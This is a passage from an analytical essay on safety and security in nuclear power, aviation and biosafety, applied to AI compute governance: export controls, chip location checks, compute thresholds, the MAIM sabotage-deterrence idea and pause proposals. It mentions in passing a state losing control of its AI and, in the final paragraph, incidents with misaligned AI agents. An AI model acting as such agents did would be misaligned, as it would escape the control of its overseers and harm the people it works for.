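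Sagan also found that the military learned little from such events. Their causes were often unclear, and units that reported their own mistakes could expect blame, so some reports were incomplete or false. The secrecy that kept information from the enemy also kept commands from learning about each other's mistakes, and it excluded the outsiders most likely to ask awkward questions. Sagan concluded that much of the safety people credited to the system was due to luck and the good sense of individuals.

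Todd La Porte replied for the high-reliability researchers in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that they had never claimed good management could rule out accidents. They had described how a few organisations achieved unusually good records and how much effort this took. La Porte was right about what his group had written, but his reply does not account for the near misses. The near misses also do not show how likely a disaster was, since something stopped each of them in time.

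After the attacks of 2001, the American government rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. Each new guard might be an insider working for the attackers. Guards may pay less attention when they think others are watching (social shirking). Managers who feel well protected may take more risks (overcompensation).

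A made-up example shows how the insider problem works. Suppose each guard has an even chance of spotting an attack, and one guard in a thousand would help the attackers, who would then be certain to succeed. With five guards, an attack succeeds 3.6% of the time, nearly always because all five miss it. With ten guards, this falls to 1.1%. With twenty, it rises to 2%, and almost all of the risk comes from insiders. Past about ten guards, vetting is a better use of money than hiring more guards.

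Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple site to test Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can backfire. Insiders could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the insider problem worse, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire by itself. A simulation like this can show that Sagan's argument is consistent, but not how many guards are insiders at any real site.

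Sagan saw a similar risk in helping new nuclear states look after their weapons. In *More Will Be Worse*, he favoured sharing technology that made weapons safer and more secure without making them readier for use. But he warned that a broad policy of sharing it could be counterproductive if it made those states too confident in how they deployed their weapons. They might also refuse the help, because discussing their weak points would reveal them to the United States.

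### Nuclear power

The thick concrete shell around a reactor keeps radioactive material in after an accident and keeps attackers out. But a barrier that delays attackers can also delay the fire brigade, and an intruder could get in through any quick exit for staff. The standard guidance on these conflicts is *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), usually called INSAG-24, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's safety advisers wrote it with help from its security advisers. INSAG-24 adds that heavy bunkers can make maintenance harder, and that guards' firing positions can put safety equipment in the line of fire.

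When a conflict is unavoidable, INSAG-24 recommends whatever minimises the overall risk to the public. This is sensible but hard to apply, because safety analysts at nuclear plants often estimate probabilities, while security analysts usually plan for a "design basis threat", the government's description of the attack that a plant must be able to withstand. A manager deciding whether to lock a fire door may therefore have an estimate of how likely a fire is but not of how likely an intrusion is.

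Most of the guidance is about who should talk to whom. One management chain at the plant should be responsible for both safety and security, and specialists in the two fields should hold joint exercises. Soldiers or police who arrive during an attack should normally consult the operator before acting on the site. If there might be no time to ask, everyone should agree in advance on what the responders will do.

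Sharing information is a harder problem, because safety staff circulate reports of faults widely so that other plants can avoid them, whereas security staff tell only those who need to know. The IAEA's 2010 guidance allows exceptions to both practices, since the public may need some general information about security and some safety studies should stay confidential. For example, a probabilistic safety analysis shows which combinations of failures would do the most damage, which would also help a saboteur. The guards need the same analysis to decide which rooms to protect most heavily.

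Keeping too much secret can also be dangerous. After 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for explosions or fires that disabled large parts of a site, using measures such as portable pumps. They kept the details confidential because this was a security order. They briefed the Japanese regulator, but it did not pass the information on to the companies that ran Japan's plants. In 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had passed on the American measures and the plant's owner had adopted them. Portable pumps work the same way after a terrorist attack or a tsunami, but the companies that needed the advice for safety never got it because it was issued as a security measure.

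The IAEA's advisers returned to the subject in 2023 with *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, which acknowledges that security specialists share too little information and that this makes security less effective. It also describes how slowly the two fields have come together. In 2009 a joint task force set out a long-term vision of merging the agency's safety standards with its security guidance. Fourteen years later the agency still published them separately, with different glossaries and with five specialist committees for safety and one for security. The advisers recommended a common glossary and, eventually, a common culture. In 2024 the agency published further advice for regulators, *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security*.

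Separate institutions are sometimes justified. The 2023 advisers thought that a separate security culture had been necessary at first, when security was new and had to compete with a much better established safety regime, but that it had largely served its purpose.

### Cockpit doors

Engineers call a lock fail-safe if it opens when the power fails, and fail-secure if it stays shut. A fire exit should be fail-safe so that people can escape, while a bank vault should be fail-secure so that thieves can't open it by cutting a wire. Designers of any device that controls access face the same choice about what it should do when something goes wrong.

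On 11 September 2001, hijackers got into the cockpits of four airliners. New international rules then required cockpit doors that could resist gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reports that an American team of designers, airlines, pilots and cabin crew judged the safety risks of stronger doors to be small compared with the risk of another intruder.

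The team had allowed for the possibility that a pilot might collapse. On the Airbus A320 that the BEA later examined, a crew member outside could enter an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody inside responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. But anyone inside could move a switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do this as often as they liked. The switch could therefore keep out a hijacker who had forced a flight attendant to give up the code. The door also unlocked if its own power failed.

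The cockpit door lock was fail-safe if the power failed or the pilot was unconscious, and secure against anyone the pilot chose to keep out. This worked as long as the person at the switch did not intend to harm the passengers.

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, who had a severe mental illness, set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked until the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The lock worked as its designers intended and, like the Mars Polar Lander, the aircraft was destroyed without any part failing to meet its specification.

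There had been a warning in November 2013, when an airliner descended into the ground in Namibia while its captain was alone in the cockpit, killing 33 people. The voice recorder picked up someone knocking and calling to get in. But a locked door had also helped in 2012, when a JetBlue captain became incoherent and left the cockpit. He tried to get back in with his code, but passengers restrained him, and the first officer landed the plane safely with help from an off-duty captain.

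Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European regulator recommended always having two people in the cockpit (AIN 2015), with a flight attendant taking the place of an absent pilot. A European task force backed the rule that July, having found no incident in which a flight attendant in the cockpit had caused harm. Germany's unions for pilots and cabin crew suggested that it could be abolished, and the BEA declined to endorse it in its final report of March 2016. In 1999 an EgyptAir captain had returned to the cockpit and still failed to stop the co-pilot from diving into the Atlantic. Co-pilots had also tried and failed to save aircraft in Japan in 1982 and Morocco in 1994. The regulator later let airlines decide, and Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, dropped the rule in 2017.

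The investigators did not recommend changing the door either. Fortune (2016) reported that their director, Rémi Jouty, explained that terrorism was still considered a greater risk than pilot suicide. According to West Hawaii Today's *Germanwings crash*, his colleague Arnaud Desjardin said that no locking system could prevent threats from both inside and outside the cockpit. That is true of any lock ultimately controlled from one side of the door. Giving control to someone on the ground would only add another person who must be trusted and a radio link that could be attacked.

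The BEA looked instead at how doctors assess pilots. Medical standards tolerate a risk of about 1% a year that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other pilot can take over. But this backup may not work against a pilot who is trying to crash. The BEA therefore suggested a target of 0.01% for mental disorders that could lead to such an act, and admitted that doctors might be unable to meet it. The Germanwings co-pilot had hidden his illness from the airline, and the doctors treating him had not told the authorities. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and was poorly insured against losing his licence. According to Euronews (2016), the investigators called for less medical secrecy and more help for pilots who fear losing their licences. These aims can conflict, since pilots may avoid seeing a doctor if they expect the doctor to report an illness.

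### The bird flu papers

Biosafety specialists try to stop dangerous organisms from escaping, and biosecurity specialists try to keep them away from dangerous people. In 2011, specialists in both fields had to consider two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had produced versions that could spread between mammals and wanted to publish their work in *Science* and *Nature*.

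That December, an American government advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board feared that someone might use those details to start a pandemic. It also knew that publication can't be undone, which is also true of publishing an AI model's weights.

Many flu researchers and public health officials objected. They wanted laboratories that monitored wild birds and poultry to be able to use the full results to recognise dangerous changes in the virus. Some of the countries most at risk had also supplied virus samples, and had a claim to see what scientists had learned from them.

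Biosafety specialists argued mainly about how strictly laboratories should contain the altered viruses, and whether anyone should do such experiments at all. Canada decided in early 2012 that only laboratories with the highest level of containment could handle the viruses, although the original teams had worked one level below that with extra precautions. Publication concerned the specialists less, because the viruses already existed and cutting paragraphs from a paper would not stop them from escaping. But publication could encourage more laboratories to do similar work, and each would be another place where an accident could happen.

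In January 2012 the researchers agreed to stop this work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February, attended mostly by flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Officials had found no practical and legal way to send the missing details only to people who needed them. In March the American board considered revised versions of the papers and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared by the end of June. One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the meeting to get that result. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence, a non-proliferation tool, before he could send his paper to the journal.

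The American government also began to require earlier reviews, so that funders would consider the dangers of such research before a paper reached a journal. In 2014, attention turned from terrorists to accidents after a series of accidents with anthrax and flu at government laboratories and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. The government paused funding for some of this research from that October until December 2017.

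Experts found it as hard to agree about accidents as about terrorism. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with the precautions in his laboratory, a worker would be dangerously infected less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used general records of laboratory infections. Fouchier had multiplied together the effects of many precautions, so his figure, like the one for the reactor's two pumps, depends on the assumption that failures are independent.

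Nobody is known to have misused the papers. This is only weak evidence that publishing them was right, because the board was worried about a very rare event, and the details will remain available indefinitely to anyone who wants them.

### Can one method deal with both?

Nancy Leveson and William Young, an American Air Force officer, proposed in 2013 that engineers should analyse accidents and attacks together. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends Leveson's earlier hazard analysis, which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. For each command, they consider how harm could result if it is missing, comes in the wrong conditions or at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. They look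 for causes, including deliberate ones, only after these steps.

Leveson and Young think security analysts should start with the losses that matter most, but usually start with lists of attackers and their techniques. There are always more techniques to list, whereas only a few losses really matter. Many remedies also work whatever the cause of the loss, as portable pumps would have at Fukushima.

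The cockpit door is a good illustration. One loss to prevent is the destruction of the aircraft, which could happen if nobody both able and willing to fly it safely can reach the controls. The command to examine is "lock":

| How the command could go wrong | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody locks the door when an intruder approaches | A distracted crew | A pilot who is helping the intruder |
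| Someone locks the door when the only pilot inside is unfit to fly | A confused pilot moves the switch | A pilot who wants to crash |
| The door stays locked too long | A jammed mechanism | A pilot who keeps resetting the lock |

An analysis like this in 2002 should have found the Germanwings scenario, but it might not have changed the door. Several pilots were already suspected of crashing airliners on purpose, and even after Germanwings the investigators preferred to keep the lock as it was. Analysts using STPA-Sec can list accidents and attacks in the same table, but they still have to judge which is worse and which is more likely. The method also doesn't work out how an attacker would respond to a new defence, whereas the models of Bier and Powell do.

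Christoph Schmittner and colleagues tried STPA-Sec on a hybrid car's battery system in 2016 and found several limitations in how it handled security. The method focuses on commands that affect a physical process, so an analyst using it can overlook an attacker who only wants to steal information. This gap is serious because openness and secrecy caused much of the trouble with nuclear weapons, nuclear power and the bird flu papers.

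Some researchers prefer to keep the two kinds of analysis separate. Zhao describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security teams work separately but exchange information at agreed points. This lets each team keep its own methods, and it resembles what INSAG-24 recommends for power stations. It depends on each team knowing what information the other needs, and the Japanese nuclear regulator evidently lacked that knowledge.

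There is little evidence about which approach works better. Zhao cites a recent review that found researchers have mostly studied how security affects safety, and that models of how each affects the other are still scarce. The IAEA's advisers wrote in 2023 that an integrated way of assessing nuclear safety and security still needed more work. Most published tests of joint methods are case studies, in which researchers apply a method to one system and report the problems they find. These can show that a method is usable and that it finds problems an earlier analysis missed. Showing that a method makes systems safer would require a long record of accidents and attacks, which no joint method has yet.

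## What should controls on computing power achieve?

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Few companies can design or make these chips, and the buildings that house them can use as much electricity as a city. Anyone who knows the number of chips and the running time can estimate how much calculation the chips did. Governments can therefore count and withhold computing power, or compute, more easily than data or ideas, which people can copy.

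In the security tradition, the aim is to keep compute from a rival, or to count it when checking that a rival follows an agreement. Safety engineers care less about who owns the chips, and many doubt that the amount of compute is worth regulating at all. Those who accept compute rules use them to select models for closer examination.

### Keeping chips from a rival

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can use to develop and run the most capable AI models, for civilian as well as military purposes. The premise is that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power, a view Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) share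 in *The Compute Coalition*.

American policy has been less steady than the premise. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. That December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. Some people who regard China as the adversary want to deny it every chip they can, while others think that selling it older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and takes customers from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips.

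Chinese companies could also rent chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions this way. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for each chip is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

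Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of several places. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. It makes an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule could still change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

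Congress may go further. In July, Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported a move to add three measures on chip exports to the annual defence bill. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but they are not yet law.

### Checking where chips are

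Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the same committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). One of the three measures, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for checking their location.

The most discussed way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal must go there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow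 network can make a chip look further away than it is, but the chip can look nearer only if someone extracts the key.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this method with the alternatives and favours a central system of timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases. It concludes that such a system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. To avoid conflicts of interest, it proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, instead of the companies that sell the chips.

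A smuggler can keep a chip off the network, so investigators have to tell stolen chips from those that are broken, in storage or behind a bad connection. Suppose one chip in a thousand stops reporting each month for innocent reasons. With six million chips in use, that makes 6,000 false leads a month, and a gang that diverted 500 chips a month would be hard to spot among them. Safety engineers' records of ordinary faults would help, since they show how many chips normally stop reporting.

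The chip industry has questioned whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Later, on 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its own tool for verifying the identity and location of its products.

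In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March lists "periodic" audits as an acceptable mechanism without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A data centre that knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the same reasoning favours putting air marshals on unpredictable flights and is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits.

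Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia can pass the check while a company in Beijing rents it. The November rule depends on data centres finding out who their customers really are.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) combines chip controls with a theory of deterrence. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is far better than human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. They compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, and argue that governments should know where each chip is and that chips should have built-in features that can disable them in the wrong hands. This non-proliferation policy is mainly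 meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. They also want the United States to make more of its own chips, because it relies heavily on factories in Taiwan.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a threat called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to deter great powers. If one state seemed close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it, then corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. A state that expected this would not try to get so far ahead. Rivals would also have a reason to attack if they thought the state would lose control of its AI, so under MAIM the risk of an accident in one country can lead to conflict with another.

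MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate after an attack. A closer precedent for MAIM is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, after which Iraq put more money and people into a secret weapons programme. For MAIM to work, a government must be able to find its rival's project, judge how close it is to success and stop it without starting a larger war.

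Finding a large project looks feasible. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, used satellite images to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). They counted and measured the cooling equipment and worked out how much power it could serve. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips, and they could tell that fans elsewhere were turning. They put the capacity of the four buildings suited to AI at 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the three buildings in operation held chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

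Judging how close a project is to success would be much harder. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for those three buildings is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and cooling towers look the same whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A government would have to rely on evidence like this to decide whether to attack, and would risk false alarms like those Scott Sagan found in the nuclear forces. The threat of bombing would also give every state a reason to hide or scatter its data centres, which would make agreements harder to verify.

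### Thresholds that trigger scrutiny

The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold itself.

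California's law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used to adjust the model after its initial training. These developers must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue over $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Developers can estimate the operations with a simple formula:

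training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

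6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

A training run of about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations is well over the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about this much computation to train. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training if it runs at 40% of its top speed, so 16,000 of them would need about 65 days for a run of this size.

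The same figures can be used to compare these thresholds with the American export rule, which limits how much compute a customer can have at one time rather than how much is used to train a model.

| Rule | What it counts | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export rule | Capacity serving companies from China and other embargoed countries | About 760 H100s | Exporters need a licence |
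| EU AI Act | Operations used in training | 10²⁵ | The Commission presumes systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Operations used in training and later changes | 10²⁶ | Developers must publish information and report incidents |

A Chinese company that rented 760 H100s would need just over a year to reach the European threshold. The export rule is therefore much stricter than the European one. A developer in Europe can exceed the threshold any number of times, provided it does the extra work.

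### Chlorine and plutonium

Other industries have long had rules based on quantity. In 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, spread dioxin over nearby towns. Under Europe's Seveso rules on major chemical accidents, a site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing accidents. At 25 tonnes it must also write a safety report and an emergency plan. For ammonia the limits are 50 and 200 tonnes, while for methyl isocyanate, which killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, the full duties start at 150 kilograms.

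The Seveso rules also cover sites that hold several substances. The amount of each substance is divided by its limit, and the first set of duties applies if the fractions add up to 1 or more. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both of the lower limits, but its total is 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, so those duties apply.

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections that check whether states are diverting civilian material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Inspectors also track smaller amounts by keeping accounts, in which the opening stock plus deliveries minus shipments should equal the closing stock. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 38, it should have 102. If inspectors measure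 101, an eighth of a significant quantity is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be off, or someone may have taken it.

Training thresholds resemble the Seveso rules on hazardous chemicals, and chip tracking resembles nuclear safeguards. Under the Seveso rules, a company that reduces its chlorine from 26 tonnes to 24 faces fewer requirements because a leak would do less harm. A state that removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a declared store also reduces the amount on site, but nuclear inspectors are there to detect such removals. A list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would not help find smuggled chips, nor would a perfect register of chips show which models were unsafe.

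The comparison also shows a weakness in the AI thresholds. They set one limit for nearly every kind of model, while the Seveso rules set lower limits for more dangerous chemicals. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was closer to the chemical approach. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the limit at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

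### Is size a guide to danger?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth of the compute. Harm also depends on what people do with a model. A small model that screens job applicants or controls a pump can do more damage than a large one that writes advertisements.

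Most safety engineers would agree with her. Aviation regulators decide how thoroughly to check software by asking what would happen if it failed. Software that could bring down an aircraft gets the strictest checks, even if it is only a few pages long.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should be a first filter. They accept that it is a crude measure of risk, but note that it is easy to calculate, outsiders can check it, and developers know roughly what it will be before training starts, when there is no model to test. Regulators should therefore use a threshold to choose which models to examine, then use test results to decide what the developer must do. The European law mostly follows this reasoning, since a developer can dispute the presumption that a model above the threshold is risky.

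Heim and Koessler's answer works well for models that a threshold catches unnecessarily, because closer review will clear them. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody reviews those. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if someone brings them to its attention. A compute threshold therefore needs to be combined with other filters, such as lower thresholds for models trained on dangerous subjects.

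Thresholds also go out of date. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Halving times from 5 to 14 months would also fit the data, so a tenfold reduction could take between 17 months and nearly four years. Newer models also use more compute after training, because they reason at length before they answer, and a count of training operations doesn't include this.

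As chips get cheaper, more developers cross any fixed threshold. When European negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, the threshold covered hardly any models besides OpenAI's GPT-4. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Hooker prefers a threshold that moves so that it always covers the most compute-intensive models of the day. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a model that can help someone make a virus does not become less dangerous when its competitors grow larger. A regulator worried about specific dangers should lower the threshold as efficiency improves, even though this means examining many more models.

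### What has denial achieved?

China has much less compute than the United States. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's main chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute in total. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, partly because export controls deny China the advanced lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese replacements are unlikely before then.

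Other measures show smaller gaps. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio of US to Chinese total compute at nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang puts it at seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The totals are closer than the production figures partly because China also has Nvidia chips, some bought legally and some smuggled.

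The controls explain at most part of the gap, because Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer were well ahead of their Chinese competitors before 2022. But the restrictions on lithography machines block the most direct way to catch up, and without them Huawei would probably be making more and better chips.

The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller, at six to nine months by Wang's estimate. If compute needs halve every eight months, a country with a ninth of the compute should take about two years to match what its rival can do today. This comparison is rough, because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers rather than to train models. Ways around the chip controls probably explain the rest of the difference. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists smuggling chips, renting them just outside China and training Chinese models on the answers of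 American ones. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies acted against all three, so the gap may widen. China can also partly compensate by releasing models that anyone can download and improve.

Even if denying China compute delays a capability by only a few months, it also limits how many copies of a model China can run, and so how much work AI can do in its laboratories, companies and armed forces. If China built a model as good as the best American one, it could still run far fewer copies than the United States could.

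### Does a lead make anyone more careful?

Critics of denial argue that it provokes a race, and that racing developers take less care. Jervis's security dilemma is a reason to expect such a race, since Beijing can't tell whether Washington wants a margin of safety or permanent superiority. Supporters answer that a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down and test its models properly.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains a model that helps to compare these claims. In a simple version, two teams have capabilities c₁ and c₂, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher c − s wins the race, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose each team knows the other's capability and thinks that losing is as bad as a disaster. The weaker team has nothing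 to lose by dropping its precautions altogether. The stronger team can then afford a safety level no higher than its lead:

s₁ = c₁ − c₂

If the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the weaker team has only 0.2, the leader can maintain 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. So a larger lead does allow more caution, as the supporters of denial claim. But the risk also depends on how much the teams fear each other. If losing were less terrible, the weaker team would keep some precautions, because it would rather lose to a careful rival than win with a dangerous machine. The leader could then be more careful too. Export controls that widen the lead but also increase the hostility therefore lower the risk in one way and raise it in another, and we can't tell from the model which effect is larger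 in practice.

The evidence on provocation is mixed. The Chinese government has denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains. Parekh cites a *New York Times* report that Huawei is now central to Chinese AI, although the first Trump administration tried to weaken the company. Huawei has also brought forward its plans for new chips. But the government made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, so it would probably have supported Huawei anyway. There is even less evidence that the controls have made Chinese developers more careless.

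Competition among American companies also weakens the case for a lead. Each leading American company's closest competitor is another American company, and export controls do not widen the lead between them. If they are all nine months ahead of China but within a few weeks of each other, those few weeks limit how long any of them can delay for safety. An American company that stopped for six months to make its models safer would still be ahead of China, but it would have lost its customers to its American competitors. The lead over China becomes useful for safety only if the government makes all of the companies slow down together.

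### Proposals to slow development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company paused. Later proposals have usually been more specific. Some limit capabilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if they became dangerous faster than it could put safeguards in place. Other proposals limit compute, such as the draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. The treaty would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations and put every cluster of more than 16 H100s under international monitoring.

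Safety engineers have a precedent for limits of this kind. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued in the 1970s that the best way to prevent leaks was to keep less of the dangerous substance, because "what you don't have, can't leak." Slower development would also give AI companies time to understand a technology before it changes, which high-reliability organisations had and AI companies lack. But a safety engineer would ask how developers will use that time, because a plant that shuts for six months and reopens with the same valves is no safer. By this standard, a limit on capabilities is better than a pause of fixed length, because the limit ends when the developer can show that the safeguards work. Its weakness is that developers may not discover a dangerous capability until after they have trained the model, whereas they can calculate how much compute the training will use beforehand.

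In the security tradition, the main concern is that a rival might cheat. Nuclear analysts calculate a "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it stopped obeying the rules. A limit on training has a breakout time too. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, if Huawei's chips run as efficiently as Nvidia's, and Colossus 2 could do it in less than three days. A treaty that limited training but left these data centres in private use would give the other side almost no warning. To guarantee a year's warning, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster of more than about 8,000 H100s. People who want a pause for safety reasons therefore also need the security tradition's chip registers and inspections.

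After a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents, Parrack proposes that the United States slow its AI development without waiting for a treaty, a policy called pacing. Parrack argues that pacing may set the country back little or not at all overall, because its real advantage over China is compute. As AI takes over more of the research, more chips mean more artificial researchers and more experiments running at once, so a country with nine times the compute could make up lost time.

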